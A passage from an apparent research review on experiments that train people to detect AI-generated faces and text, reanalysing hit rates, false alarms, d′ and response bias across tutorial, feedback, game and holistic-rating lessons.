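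Effort is a less convincing explanation, because a bonus for accuracy did not help in the dating-profile experiment and the Czech participants improved without being paid for correct answers. The Czech volunteers may still have read more carefully than the paid online workers in the study by Jakesch and colleagues, who typically spent 14 seconds on a profile, especially since the Czech researchers excluded 33 people who failed the attention checks.

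Group A's result in the boundary game fits least well. Its players did not improve over 46 rounds of full feedback, although GPT-2 made plenty of visible mistakes. The game's coarse scoring could have hidden a small gain, and students who got the same credit whatever they scored may not have studied the answers. GPT-2's errors may also have varied so much between passages that learning from one did not help with the next, whereas GPT-4o's readable Czech was much the same in every pair. An experiment could test this last explanation by giving people the same feedback on two sets of text, one in which a single cue recurs and one in which the cues keep changing.

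## Experiments that taught people the visible errors in synthetic faces

People who teach others to recognise synthetic faces can point at the mistakes, which is seldom possible with text. GANs produce odd teeth and earrings, glasses whose frames merge with the skin, and backgrounds that could not exist. Farid notes in *How realistic are AI-generated faces?* that viewers look mainly at the eyes and mouth and often miss glaring errors elsewhere. If that is why people fail, a few minutes of instruction on where to look should help a great deal.

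Lessons on the visible errors in synthetic faces have had mixed results in experiments, though Dawel and colleagues, who train people on overall impressions instead, call such lessons largely ineffective. The results depend a lot on whether one counts only the fakes that people catch or also the real faces that they wrongly reject.

### A tutorial with feedback

Nightingale and Farid (2022), in *AI-synthesized faces are indistinguishable from real faces and more trustworthy*, assembled 400 faces from StyleGAN2 and 400 photographs of real people of similar age, race, gender and appearance. An untrained group of 315 people judged 128 faces each, half of them synthetic, and got 48.2% right. Another 219 people first saw a short tutorial with examples of typical artefacts, and learned after each answer whether it was right. They got 59.0% right.

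The untrained people were as likely to call a real face synthetic as to call a synthetic face real, which puts their d′ at about −0.09. If the trained people also favored neither answer, their d′ was about 0.46. They told real and synthetic faces apart better than the untrained people did but still misjudged about two faces in five, and Nightingale and Farid describe the improvement as slight.

The researchers introduced the tutorial and the feedback together, so we cannot tell which helped by comparing the groups. However, accuracy was about the same on the last 64 faces as on the first 64, and it would have risen if people had kept learning from feedback. Feedback therefore seems to have added little to the tutorial, unless people learned all they could from it within the first few faces.

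Bray, Johnson and Kleinberg (2022), in *Testing Human Ability To Detect "Deepfake" Images of Human Faces*, raise two further objections. Nightingale and Farid did not assign people to the groups at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Nightingale and Farid also discarded synthetic faces with obvious artefacts before teaching people to look for artefacts. This makes the test more realistic in one respect, since a fraudster who needs a single profile picture can also discard flawed faces. But the experiment therefore provides little evidence of how well the lesson would work on a generator's ordinary output.

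### Advice without feedback

Bray and colleagues designed an experiment to avoid these problems. They recruited 280 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and randomly assigned them to four groups. Each participant judged 20 faces, drawn at random from 50 StyleGAN2 faces and 50 real photographs. The photographs came from the Flickr collection used to train StyleGAN2. The researchers did not remove any synthetic faces for looking odd.

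One group looked at 20 synthetic faces, labelled as such, before the test. Another read a list of ten telltale errors, each with a description and two example pictures. The list included mismatched earrings, strange clothing fabric, distorted text and warped faces in the background. A third group read the same list and also saw the names of the errors beneath every test picture. The control group ranked greeting messages by how professional and uplifting they seemed, so that all four groups did a task before the test.

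| Preparation | People | Accuracy | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated task | 72 | 59.7% | 51.8% | 31.6% | 0.52 | +0.22 |
| Labelled examples | 65 | 60.5% | 62.0% | 40.4% | 0.55 | −0.03 |
| List of errors | 82 | 64.2% | 62.3% | 34.2% | 0.72 | +0.05 |
| List with reminders | 61 | 64.3% | 69.1% | 39.5% | 0.76 | −0.12 |

The values of d′ and c are approximate and were calculated from the group averages. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. Bray and colleagues also calculated d′ for each participant and again found no significant difference, although the result was close to the usual threshold (p ≈ 0.06).

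Labelled examples made people more likely to call a face synthetic but barely better at telling synthetic faces from real ones. The hit rate rose by 10 points and the false-alarm rate by 9. People in this group called about 10 of their 20 faces synthetic, compared with 8.4 in the control group, though both groups had seen about 10 synthetic faces. More examples might have worked better, but the evidence is poor. In an earlier experiment that Bray and colleagues review, 20 people looked at 10,000 real and 10,000 synthetic faces with labels and then got 64% right on faces from the original StyleGAN. That experiment had no untrained group, so it is unknown whether the training had any effect.

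The list of errors looks more promising. Bray and colleagues chose the size of their experiment to detect a moderate effect, so they could easily have missed a small one. Pooled together, the two groups that read the list beat the control group by 4.5 points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.5 to 8.6. The researchers did not plan that comparison, so it is weak evidence of a benefit. Still, the experiment is better evidence against a large gain than against a small one. Bray and colleagues reply that a gain of about two points would have little practical value.

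Participants also explained each answer and clicked on the part of the picture that had persuaded them, so the researchers could see how well each clue worked. When people cited mismatched earrings as evidence that a face was synthetic, they were right about eight times for every time they were wrong. The ratio was about five to one for strange fabric, four to one for asymmetrical glasses, and two to one for colour bleeding in from the background. But people who had read the list used these four clues in only 27% of their answers, presumably because most faces did not show them. People most often cited an accessory that made no sense, but real people also wear odd things, and those who cited this clue were wrong almost as often as they were right.

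This helps to explain why the list led people to answer "synthetic" more often, both correctly and incorrectly. Even a reliable error doesn't help viewers identify a synthetic face that lacks it, and viewers who are looking for ten different errors will tend to think they see one, even in a real face. A shorter list might lead to fewer of these mistakes, but fewer synthetic faces would contain any of the errors on it.

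Bray and colleagues showed the pictures at 720 by 720 pixels, and people took 78 seconds on average to judge and explain each one. On Instagram, where a profile picture may be 110 pixels wide, a mismatched earring would be very hard to see. Eye position, however, may work better as a clue online than in these experiments. Farid points out that StyleGAN puts the eyes in the same position in every picture. Ordinary profile pictures vary, but the creators of the Flickr collection aligned all its faces automatically, so eye position could not help people tell synthetic faces from the real ones in that collection.

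The lessons had little effect on confidence, which averaged 6.8 on a nine-point scale. People who were more confident overall were not more accurate. Within each person's answers, confidence and accuracy were unrelated in the control group (a correlation of 0.06) and weakly related among people who had read the list once (0.21).

### More fakes caught, more real faces rejected

*Training humans for synthetic face image detection* (Rehman, Meier and colleagues, 2025), a German study, found a much larger rise in suspicion. In the study, 184 people judged 32 faces, with up to 15 seconds for each. Half the faces were real, and the rest came in equal numbers from StyleGAN2 and an online service that uses a diffusion model. After 16 faces, 95 participants had a training session, while the other 89 could take a five-minute coffee break.

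The session began with a method from a course on matching photographs of strangers. Trainees learned to divide a face into regions and inspect them in order: ears, eyes, lower face, forehead and face shape, and finally hair. They then studied pictures with errors in skin texture, symmetry, facial features, accessories and make-up, and background. They did not practise on any faces, and they got no feedback during the test.

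Afterwards, trained people recognised 79.1% of the synthetic faces, compared with 58.3% for people who had taken a break. But they recognised only 63.2% of the real faces, compared with 78.4% for the break group. Overall accuracy was 71.1% for the trained group and 68.3% for the break group, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). The trained group did improve significantly on its own earlier score.

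The trained group's hit rate of 79.1% (z = 0.81) and false-alarm rate of 36.8% (z = −0.34) give a d′ of about 1.15 and a c of about −0.24, compared with 0.99 and +0.29 for the control group. The trained group was therefore slightly better at telling the faces apart (higher d′) and much more willing to call a face synthetic (lower c). Most of the increase in hits came from that willingness, because a group with the controls' d′ and the trained group's c would have caught 77% of the synthetic faces, almost as many as the trained group did.

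These figures come from group averages, and the averages hide a big difference between the two generators.

| | Trained, before | Trained, after | Control, before | Control, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real faces called synthetic | 22.1% | 36.8% | 21.4% | 21.6% |
| GAN faces called synthetic | 25.3% | 63.2% | 24.7% | 23.9% |
| Diffusion faces called synthetic | 88.7% | 95.0% | 90.5% | 92.7% |
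| d′, all faces | 0.94 | 1.15 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| d′, GAN faces against real | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| d′, diffusion faces against real | 1.98 | 1.98 | 2.10 | 2.24 |
| c, all faces | +0.30 | −0.24 | +0.30 | +0.29 |

A single d′ for all synthetic faces is misleading because untrained people caught nine in ten diffusion faces but only a quarter of the GAN faces. Calculated separately, d′ did not change for diffusion faces but rose from almost zero to 0.67 for GAN faces. Greater suspicion alone would have raised the share of GAN faces caught from 25% to about 41%, but trained people caught 63%. By this estimate, suspicion explains about half of the rise in the overall hit rate, and trained people did learn something about StyleGAN2 faces.

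How much participants learned is uncertain, since each half of the test had only four GAN faces. Rehman and colleagues warn that such small numbers do not support definite claims. They also used only one diffusion service, and its faces were so easy to spot that they left little room for training to improve detection. According to Lancaster University's announcement *AI faces trusted more than faces of real people warn researchers*, people there likewise rated diffusion faces as less realistic than GAN faces. But people could barely tell Pavão's hand-picked Midjourney pictures from photographs, so diffusion faces are not always easy to spot.

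The value of the training depends on how common synthetic faces are. If 10 in 1,000 profile pictures were synthetic, a trained moderator would catch eight of them at the rates in this experiment, but would also mistake 365 real faces for synthetic ones. An untrained moderator would catch six and mistake 214 real faces.

In a preliminary report from Lancaster, *AI Synthesised Faces*, training raised people's scores without clearly improving their ability to tell real faces from synthetic ones. McGuire, Nightingale and Taylor (2025) used tutorials on visual errors to prepare people for a mixture of real, GAN and diffusion faces. The trained group got 62.0% right, clearly more than the control group's 55.0%. But sensitivity (d′) was 0.34 with training and 0.26 without, a difference well within the range of chance, while the measure of response bias (c) fell from 0.01 without training to −0.56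 with it.

The likely explanation is the mix of faces. A test with equal numbers of real, GAN and diffusion faces would be two-thirds synthetic, and the reported d′ and c predict accuracy of about 63% and 55% for the two groups on such a test. If half the faces had been real and half synthetic, both groups would have scored between 55% and 56%. McGuire and colleagues had not finished their analysis, but they conclude that synthetic faces have become too realistic for simple training to work.

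### Why trained people only reached chance

The best-known recent experiment seems to contradict this pessimism. In *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025) trained participants for about five minutes and found a statistically clear gain in d′. They tested ordinary people recruited online as well as super-recognizers, who score far above average on standard tests of face recognition.

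The synthetic faces came from StyleGAN3, the successor to StyleGAN2. Participants judged 80 of them and 80 real photographs, and had up to ten seconds for each. The trained groups first saw six synthetic faces with captions that pointed out what was wrong, such as a middle tooth or an odd join between hair and forehead. They then judged ten faces, with feedback after each answer, and looked at the six examples again. None of the training faces appeared in the test.

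Gray and colleagues also ran a version in which people saw a real and a synthetic face side by side, matched for apparent gender and ethnicity, and had to pick the synthetic one. Each group in the table had between 61 and 76 people, and nobody was in more than one group.

| | Single faces: hit rate | Single faces: d′ | Single faces: c | Pairs: accuracy | Pairs: d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people, untrained | 31% | −0.49 | +0.34 | 42% | −0.32 |
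| Ordinary people, trained | 51% | −0.07 | 0.00 | 48% | −0.09 |
| Super-recognizers, untrained | 41% | 0.02 | +0.32 | 54% | 0.18 |
| Super-recognizers, trained | 64% | 0.74 | −0.02 | 64% | 0.58 |

The training improved d′ in both versions, so it did more than make people suspicious. But ordinary people had started well below chance because of AI hyperrealism, and the training only brought them up to chance, so they still could not tell real faces from synthetic ones.

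Press coverage made the result sound better than it was. The University of Reading's *Five minutes of training could help you spot fake AI faces* reported the rise from 31% to 51% as a rise in accuracy and compared it with the 50% expected from guessing. Live Science's *AI is getting better and better at generating faces* said in its headline that readers could train to spot the fakes. ScienceAlert did point out that ordinary people performed at about chance level after training.

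The 31% and the 51% are hit rates, which have no fixed chance level and mean little without the false-alarm rates. The reported values of d′ and c imply that ordinary people called real faces synthetic about 46% of the time without training and about 51% of the time with it. So after training, they were about as likely to call a real face synthetic as a synthetic one. More than half of the increase in their hit rate came from the change in c. Super-recognizers, by contrast, caught more synthetic faces with training while calling about 37% of real faces synthetic, the same as without it.

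The same confusion may have affected the paper's account of earlier work. Gray and colleagues report 51% accuracy for the control group in Bray and colleagues' experiment, which would make the lessons in that experiment look like a considerable success. The group's accuracy was in fact 59.7%, and its hit rate was 51.8%.

The lesson raised d′ by 0.42 for ordinary people here, about as much as the tutorial and feedback did in Nightingale and Farid's study (about 0.55). The main difference was in performance before training. Gray and colleagues think that StyleGAN3 faces are more realistic than those of its predecessor. Their choice of pictures probably mattered too, because they left out glasses, hats and second people in the background, which are some of the places where StyleGAN errors are easiest to find.

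The lesson also did not cover hyperrealism directly. Trainees learned that a bad hairline means a face is synthetic, but not that a familiar, well-proportioned face is more likely to be synthetic than an unusual one. When a face had no visible error, they probably relied on the same misleading impression as before, and their mistakes on those faces would have cancelled out their gains on the others.

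Gray and colleagues argue that the training helped with most synthetic faces, not only a few badly flawed ones. When people judged faces one at a time, accuracy rose by more than 10 points on 47 of the 80 synthetic faces for ordinary people and on 55 for super-recognizers. However, greater suspicion would also raise accuracy on all synthetic faces. In the paired version, where suspicion cannot help, only 30 of the 80 synthetic faces improved by that much for ordinary people, and 28 got worse. For super-recognizers, 40 improved by that much and 20 got worse. Many of these changes are noise, because each group gave only about 60 answers per face, but the paired results fit training that helped with some faces and not others.

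Part of the gain may also have come from looking longer. Trained people spent about twice as long on a single face as untrained people, 3.0 seconds instead of 1.6 for the ordinary groups and 4.3 instead of 2.2 for super-recognizers. Among trained ordinary people judging single faces, the slower ones tended to have higher d′ (a correlation of 0.32). Slowing people down would be a valid way for training to work, but simply telling them to take their time might then bring some of the same benefit. Time alone is not enough, since another untrained group of ordinary volunteers spent 2.3 seconds on each single face and did no better than the untrained group that spent 1.6.

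Feedback probably explains why Gray and colleagues' trainees ended with a response bias (c) of almost exactly zero, whereas Rehman and colleagues' trainees, who got no feedback, became too suspicious of real faces. Ten corrected answers are enough for people to notice that they are rejecting too many real faces. *The Impact of Feedback on Perceptual Decision-Making and Metacognition* supports this reading. In its two experiments on another perceptual task, with 518 adults in all, feedback after each answer reduced people's bias but did not change their sensitivity. Nightingale and Farid's participants also fit this pattern, since their performance stayed flat over 128 corrected answers. If this reading is right, people in these experiments learned mostly from the examples of artefacts, and feedback kept them from judging too many real faces to be synthetic.

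Gray and colleagues tested people only immediately after the lesson, so their experiment does not show how long the improvement lasts.

### Morphed passport photographs

All these lessons depend on errors that remain visible. Two experiments on morphs, a related forgery that blends two people's faces into one photograph, show what happens when someone removes those errors. If a morph resembles both people closely enough, one can use it to apply for a passport and the other can travel on that passport.

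Robertson, Mungall and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting morphed passport photos*, recruited 80 visitors at a public science workshop. The visitors looked at sets of ten passport-style photographs, five of them morphs, and tried to pick out the digitally manipulated ones. Everyone then read two tips, which were to look for the ghostly outline of a second face and the outline of another person's hair across the forehead. Half of the visitors then practised on 20 pairs, each with one morph and one genuine photograph. After each choice, they saw the right answer and had three more seconds to study the morph. The others did an unrelated search task with letters and numbers. Finally, everyone judged new sets of ten.

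Both groups improved greatly. With the tips alone, d′ rose from 0.70 to 2.29, and with tips and practice it rose from 0.45 to 2.62. Hit rates rose from about half to 71% and 79%, while false-alarm rates fell from around 25% to 7%. Greater suspicion cannot explain the improvement, because people caught more synthetic faces while mislabeling fewer real photographs. Practice with feedback added significantly to the gain, but most of it came from the two tips.

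Some of the improvement came from a clearer task, since nobody had told the visitors before the tips that the manipulated photographs were blends of two faces. The errors were also crude. The researchers blended the photographs with standard software and did not retouch the results, so many morphs showed the outlines that the tips described.

Kramer, Mireku and colleagues (*Face morphing attacks*, 2019) repeated the procedure with 80 new people and better forgeries. They used the same blending software, then removed the visible traces in Photoshop, as a careful criminal would. They also rewrote the tips to suit the new pictures, telling people to look for overly smooth skin and irregular hair texture. They explained from the outset that a morph is a blend of two faces.

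This time, accuracy was practically the same before and after the lesson, whether or not people had practised. During the 20 practice pairs, people chose the morph 51.3% of the time, compared with 89% for the visitors whom Robertson and colleagues trained. They scored 54% on the first five pairs and 47% on the last five, so correction after every answer did not help them.

Kramer and colleagues changed both the pictures and the tips, and their participants knew from the start what a morph was, so the retouching may not explain the whole difference. It is still the most likely cause of most of the difference, because both experiments used the same kind of practice, feedback on pairs, and people succeeded at it only with the untouched morphs. In a later experiment in the same paper, a simple computer model recognised high-quality morphs better than people did, so the retouched pictures still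 differed from genuine photographs in ways that neither the tips nor the practice had taught anyone to see.

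## Experiments that compared ways of teaching people to judge images

Most of the lessons on synthetic faces combined several elements, so comparing trained with untrained people cannot show which element helped. To find out, experimenters have to give different lessons to different groups and test everyone on the same kind of pictures.

### Cues, pictures, a game and feedback

Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment*, recruited 1,200 Americans through Prolific and randomly assigned each person to one of five short lessons or to no lesson. The written lesson listed five common signs of a fake picture: anatomical errors such as merged fingers, a look that is too perfect, useless objects or garbled text, impossible shadows and reflections, and culturally or historically implausible scenes. The picture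 lesson illustrated each sign with a fake image and a sentence pointing out the error. In the game, people saw the same signs and images and had 30 seconds to find and click on each error for points.

In the feedback lesson, people judged five similar fakes and five real photographs without hints, and learned after each answer whether they were right. The last group read a paragraph about how image generators learn from millions of pictures.

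Everyone then judged 15 pictures, ten fake and five real, of everyday scenes, portraits and supposed news events. Half of the fakes had already fooled or amused many people online, and most of the others came from Midjourney or OpenAI's DALL-E 3. Two weeks later, people judged a different set of 15. The researchers kept 1,112 people for the first test, about 185 in each group, and 764 for the second.

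| Lesson | Fakes caught, at once | Real images recognised, at once | d′ | c | Fakes caught, two weeks | Real images recognised, two weeks | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.3% | 84.0% | 1.28 | +0.35 | 63.5% | 81.7% | 1.25 |
| Written cues | 68.8% | 83.0% | 1.44 | +0.23 | 68.1% | 81.0% | 1.35 |
| Cues with pictures | 74.3% | 80.0% | 1.49 | +0.09 | 68.4% | 80.2% | 1.33 |
| Game | 65.7% | 81.4% | 1.30 | +0.24 | 61.5% | 82.7% | 1.23 |
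| Feedback only | 60.0% | 84.3% | 1.26 | +0.38 | 63.6% | 84.9% | 1.38 |
| How generators work | 64.5% | 84.0% | 1.37 | +0.31 | 64.0% | 81.4% | 1.25 |

The values of d′ and c are approximate and follow from the group averages.

Only the written cues and the cues with pictures significantly raised the share of fakes that people caught immediately after the lesson. Feedback alone made no difference. People given only feedback caught 60.0% of the fakes, 14 points fewer than people who had seen much the same fakes with the errors pointed out. They were still the most confident group, at 74 on a 100-point scale compared with 68 for untrained people, although that difference could be due to chance.

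This was a weak test of feedback, however, because it had only ten rounds and, as Geissler and colleagues admit, the fakes in the lessons were not fully photorealistic. Many people probably recognised the fakes anyway and learned little from being told they were right.

Geissler and colleagues conclude that their lessons improved detection without making people distrust real images. The evidence that the lessons didn't increase distrust is weak. People who had the picture lesson recognised 4 points fewer of the real images than untrained people did, with a 98% confidence interval from a gain of about 1 point to a loss of about 9. The researchers had decided to treat differences of up to 5 points as negligible, but their test was inconclusive, so it is not evidence that the lesson was harmless.

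The criterion, c, also fell from +0.35 to +0.09. A group with the untrained people's d′ and the picture group's c would have caught about 71% of the fakes. By this estimate, more than 9 of the 13 extra percentage points came from people being more willing to answer "fake", and fewer than 4 from being better at telling fake images from real ones.

That readiness helped people's scores because the test had ten fake images and only five real ones. Someone who called everything fake would have scored 67%. Untrained people called only 46% of the pictures fake, so becoming more suspicious could raise their scores a lot. The picture lesson raised overall accuracy on this test from 69% to 76%. With equal numbers of fake and real images, the same people would have gone from 73% to 77%.

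Geissler and colleagues describe an experiment by Guo and colleagues that found a clearer loss of trust. Participants judged news headlines with pictures. Advice about fake images helped them more than general advice about misinformation, but it also made them worse at recognising real images. The two experiments may differ because headlines give people other reasons to disbelieve a picture.

### The repeat, and what lasted

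Geissler and colleagues then repeated the whole experiment with 600 new people and kept 561 of them. This time they registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance.

| Lesson | Fakes caught, at once | Real images recognised, at once | d′ | c | Fakes caught, two weeks | Real images recognised, two weeks | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.5% | 83.3% | 1.45 | +0.24 | 68.9% | 78.7% | 1.29 |
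| Written cues | 79.8% | 77.7% | 1.59 | −0.04 | 75.8% | 76.0% | 1.40 |
| Cues with pictures | 81.1% | 83.1% | 1.84 | +0.04 | 77.5% | 75.7% | 1.45 |
| Game | 77.7% | 74.8% | 1.43 | −0.05 | 75.1% | 79.4% | 1.50 |
| Feedback only | 69.2% | 85.0% | 1.54 | +0.27 | 74.9% | 81.5% | 1.57 |
| How generators work | 71.8% | 80.2% | 1.43 | +0.14 | 69.3% | 78.5% | 1.30 |

The picture lesson worked even better in this experiment. People who took it caught 12.6 percentage points more of the fakes than untrained people and recognised almost exactly as many real images. Together, the two experiments are good evidence that showing people an error teaches them more than describing it, and that both teach more than ten rounds of feedback.

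Players of the game caught 9 percentage points more of the fakes than untrained people did but recognised 8.5 points fewer of the real images, so their d′ was no higher. A test that used only fakes would have made the game look effective. The game used the same hints and images as the picture lesson, so its content cannot explain why the results differed. One possible explanation is that players who did not find an error in time never learned where it was, whereas the picture lesson pointed out every error in words.

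In the first experiment, no lesson had a significant effect after two weeks, and the picture group's lead over untrained people in catching fakes had shrunk from 13 points to 5. In the repeat, the picture group still had a significant lead of 8.6 points, but it now recognised 3 points fewer of the real images. By a similar estimate to the earlier one, about 6 of the 8.6 points came from the criterion. Much of the lasting effect may therefore have been a greater readiness to call any image fake, though each person judged only five real images, too few for a precise answer.

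In both experiments, the feedback group had the highest d′ after two weeks. This was probably chance, because the group did not catch significantly more fakes than the untrained group in either experiment, and a skill that is absent right after a lesson is unlikely to appear two weeks later. A larger experiment could check this.

The lessons had no reliable effect on what people would share. In the first experiment, three of the lessons made people less willing to share pictures they had correctly recognised as fake, but this effect did not appear when the experiment was repeated.

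### Showing trainees real faces too

The picture lesson and the game showed people only fakes. In *A Study of Training Strategies on Enhancing Human Detection of AI-Synthesized Faces*, Chen, Seo and colleagues (2025) found signs that repeated lessons of this kind push people towards calling everything fake. They compared three lessons by testing 237 Americans. Each person took three tests of 32 faces, the first before any training and each of the other two after a lesson. Half the faces in every test were real, a quarter came from StyleGAN2 and a quarter from StyleGAN3.

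The artefact lesson described errors in accessories, skin texture and background, with enlarged examples. The generation lesson was presented as showing how synthetic faces are made. Trainees pressed a button to see three real faces, then another to see a synthetic face of the same race and gender. They did this eight times. A third group had both lessons.

A GAN does not blend three particular photographs, so the generation lesson could not have taught anyone much about generators. It did give trainees labelled real and synthetic faces to compare. Chen and colleagues call it implicit training because it included no instructions on what to look for.

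Across all groups, participants identified 52.0% of the synthetic faces before training, 71.3% after one lesson and 70.0% after two. The share of real faces they correctly identified fell from 64.0% to 59.2% and then 56.8%. These rates give a d′ of about 0.41 before training, 0.79 after one lesson and 0.70 after two. Participants became better at telling real faces from synthetic ones after the first lesson, but the second brought no further improvement. The experiment had no untrained group, so practice could have contributed to the gain, although the people who took a coffee break in Rehman and colleagues' experiment did not improve between tests.

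The three lessons differed most on StyleGAN2 faces, which Nightingale and Farid had already cleared of obvious errors.

| | Artefacts | Generation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 faces caught, before training | about 35% | 36% | 38% |
| StyleGAN2 faces caught, average of the two later tests | about 61% | about 51% | about 61% |
| Real faces recognised, after one lesson | 59.1% | 56.9% | 61.7% |
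| Real faces recognised, after two lessons | 54.0% | 56.0% | 60.5% |
| d′, StyleGAN2 against real, average of the two later tests | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0.57 |

Some of these figures are approximate because they were calculated from averages over several tests. Before training, d′ for StyleGAN2 faces was about zero across the groups. The generation lesson therefore helped least, and about half of its extra hits came from participants becoming more inclined to call any face fake. The group with both lessons improved most, and its accuracy on real faces fell least. But its advantage over the generation group only just reached the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.050), and the difference between the generation and artefact groups was not significant (p = 0.19). With StyleGAN3 faces, the three groups performed alike.

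Chen and colleagues argue that trainees need to see real faces as well as synthetic ones. In the artefact group, which saw no real faces in training, recognition of real faces fell by another 5 points after the second lesson, while the other groups lost about 1 point. The fall was steepest among people who had initially scored above the median. Those in the artefact group went from recognising 75.8% of real faces to 53.7%, while those in the generation group went from 77.7% to 71.9%. The best scorers on one test tend to do somewhat worse when tested again, but that would affect all the groups.

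Results from Bray and colleagues give the argument some support, since their trainees became more suspicious after seeing 20 synthetic faces and no real ones. But it doesn't explain why the generation group, which saw many real faces, recognised only 56.9% of them after its first lesson, fewer than the artefact group did. Real examples may stop suspicion from growing with each lesson but not prevent it from arising.

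People did not notice that their answers about real faces were becoming less accurate. Their confidence in those answers stayed at about 80% throughout.

### Attention to the whole face

The earlier lessons that worked taught people to look for errors. Dawel and colleagues got a much larger improvement without mentioning errors. They trained 45 people in person for about an hour, showing them faces labeled as real or AI-generated. Trainees rated the faces on six overall qualities: distinctiveness, memorability, proportion, symmetry, attractiveness and expressiveness.

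Yildirim's *Scientists Think This Is the Best Way to Detect AI Slop Imagery* (2026) reports that the training had six blocks of 96 trials. *Foto-detektivi* (2026), a BBC report that the Bosnian newspaper Oslobođenje republished, puts the number of faces at about 100, half of them real. Trainees therefore probably rated the same 96 faces once for each quality.

Scientific American's *How to spot an AI-generated face, according to science* explains that AI-generated faces tend to be more symmetrical, better proportioned and more attractive than real ones, and less expressive, distinctive and memorable. The trainers did not tell trainees about these differences, so trainees had to learn them from the labels. They also got no corrective feedback, because they saw the label first and made no guess.

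In one of the tests, people saw three faces and had to find the AI-generated one. Oslobođenje reports that they were right 41% of the time before training and 81% afterwards. Guessing would give 33%. Under the usual assumptions, these scores correspond to a d′ of about 0.26 before training and 1.7 after. With the same skill, people judging single faces, half of them synthetic, would be right roughly 55% of the time before training and 80% after. Being more inclined to call faces fake doesn't help someone pick one face out of three, so this is a real gain in discrimination. It is about twice the gain that Gray and colleagues got from teaching super-recognizers about artefacts.

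Everyone improved, and the best trainees made almost no mistakes. After training, people's confidence was also a reasonable guide to their accuracy, which it had not been before. Dawel and colleagues ruled out practice as the explanation with a control study in which people took the tests twice.

Two of the paper's co-authors, Eric Mah and James Tanaka of the University of Victoria in Canada, repeated the training online with new volunteers. It took about 30 minutes, according to *New study contributed to by UVic Different Minds Lab successfully trains humans*, an article in the university's student newspaper, The Martlet. MacLaurin reports in *Humans trained to spot AI faces in battle against deepfake fraud* that accuracy rose by "nearly 30 per cent" and people answered faster. A gain of nearly 30 percentage points would be large, though smaller than the 40 points on the three-face test,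 while a relative increase of that size would take someone who started at 41% to only about 53%. Mah says that the new group improved as much as the first, which makes percentage points the more likely meaning. The Canadian team analysed its data separately, but a replication by people with no part in the original study would be more convincing.

Dawel and colleagues' trainees practised much more than those in the other studies, so the six qualities may not be the only reason their training worked. They made 576 ratings of labelled faces, half of them real. Gray and colleagues' trainees had about five minutes of training, and the picture lesson in Geissler and colleagues' experiments used five images. Comparing labelled faces for errors might also have worked better if people had done it for an hour instead of a few minutes. Testing people twice without training can't separate the effect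 of the six qualities from the effect of more practice. That would require another group that sees the same labelled faces for the same time but rates something irrelevant, such as hair colour.

Some evidence indicates that labels are not enough. In the experiment with 20,000 labelled faces that Bray and colleagues review, people reached only 64% accuracy, even though the faces came from an older generator and should have been easier to judge. Nightingale and Farid's participants did not improve over 128 faces with feedback. Both results suggest that people can look at many labelled faces without noticing how real and generated ones differ, and that the ratings helped by directing attention to those differences.

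### Impressions read backwards

Dawel and colleagues explain why ratings help so much by suggesting that people already perceive the difference between real and synthetic faces but draw the wrong conclusion from it. People expect a fake to look strange, so they take a regular, familiar face for a real person and suspect a machine when a face looks a little odd. Usually the regular face is the synthetic one and the odd face is real. On this account, training only has to correct what people infer from what they see, without teaching them to see anything new.

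This would explain how people can perceive a difference clearly and still perform at chance. Suppose, for the sake of illustration, that a viewer uses six independent cues and gives them equal weight. Each cue alone would give a d′ of 0.7 if read correctly. The viewer's overall d′ depends on how many cues the viewer reads backwards:

| Cues read correctly | Cues read backwards | Overall d′ |
|---|---|---|
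| 6 | 0 | 1.71 |
| 5 | 1 | 1.14 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | −0.57 |

A viewer who reads three of the six impressions backwards does no better than chance, but would do very well by reversing those three. Real impressions overlap, as symmetrical faces also tend to look attractive, so correcting each one would help less than in this example.

The same thing seems to happen with text, as when Milička and colleagues' Czech readers took the more readable passage for the human one.

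But the evidence does not support the idea for all six qualities. ANU says that untrained people often take symmetry, proportion and attractiveness as signs of a human. Of these three, Miller and colleagues' viewers had misread only proportion, and had given the other two too little weight. Clare Sutherland, another co-author, similarly says in a version of the ANU announcement that some first impressions help and others mislead. Training probably corrects several faults at once, including reading cues backwards.

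Before training, the trainees scored 41% on the three-face test, slightly above chance, so their impressions cannot all have been misleading. Viewers in *AI Hyperrealism* were below chance, with a d′ of −0.49. If they had reversed every answer, they would have reached +0.49, or about 60% accuracy. That is far short of Dawel and colleagues' 80%, so their trainees cannot have reached that score just by reversing their answers. They must have learned which impressions to trust and how far.

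*Enhancing Human Detection of Real and AI-Generated Hyperrealistic Faces* reports a plainer example of reversal, from four preregistered experiments with 661 people and StyleGAN2 faces. The lesson, called DISCERN-AI, described the visual features that distinguish real faces from synthetic ones and then gave people examples to learn from. People who didn't take the lesson performed below chance in every experiment, while those who did performed above chance. In two of the experiments, people took a shortened lesson and were still above chance 20 days later. This is better evidence of lasting discrimination than Geissler and colleagues' experiments provide, because greater suspicion cannot turn a negative d′ into a positive one. However, the lesson combined instruction with examples, so the results don't show whether either would have been enough alone.

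One way to test the explanation more directly would be to have people rate unlabelled faces for symmetry and memorability before and after training. If training changes only what people infer from a face, their ratings should stay the same. If their ratings of real and synthetic faces move further apart, they have learned to see differences they missed before.

An even simpler experiment would be to tell people whether real or generated faces have more of each quality, then test them immediately. If that information is all they lack, a few sentences should produce most of the improvement that an hour of rating does. If they don't, trainees must be learning something that is hard to put into words, such as exactly how symmetrical a real face tends to be.

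The most demanding test would use faces that don't fit the pattern, such as very symmetrical and attractive real people and synthetic faces with odd proportions. Trainees who rely on the six qualities should do worse on these than people with no training. The test would also help show how often moderators with this training might reject real profile pictures because the people in them are good-looking.

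### Other generators and other media

Nobody has shown that Dawel and colleagues' training works on faces made by generators other than StyleGAN. ANU says the next question is whether it does, and the team is still working on making the benefits last.

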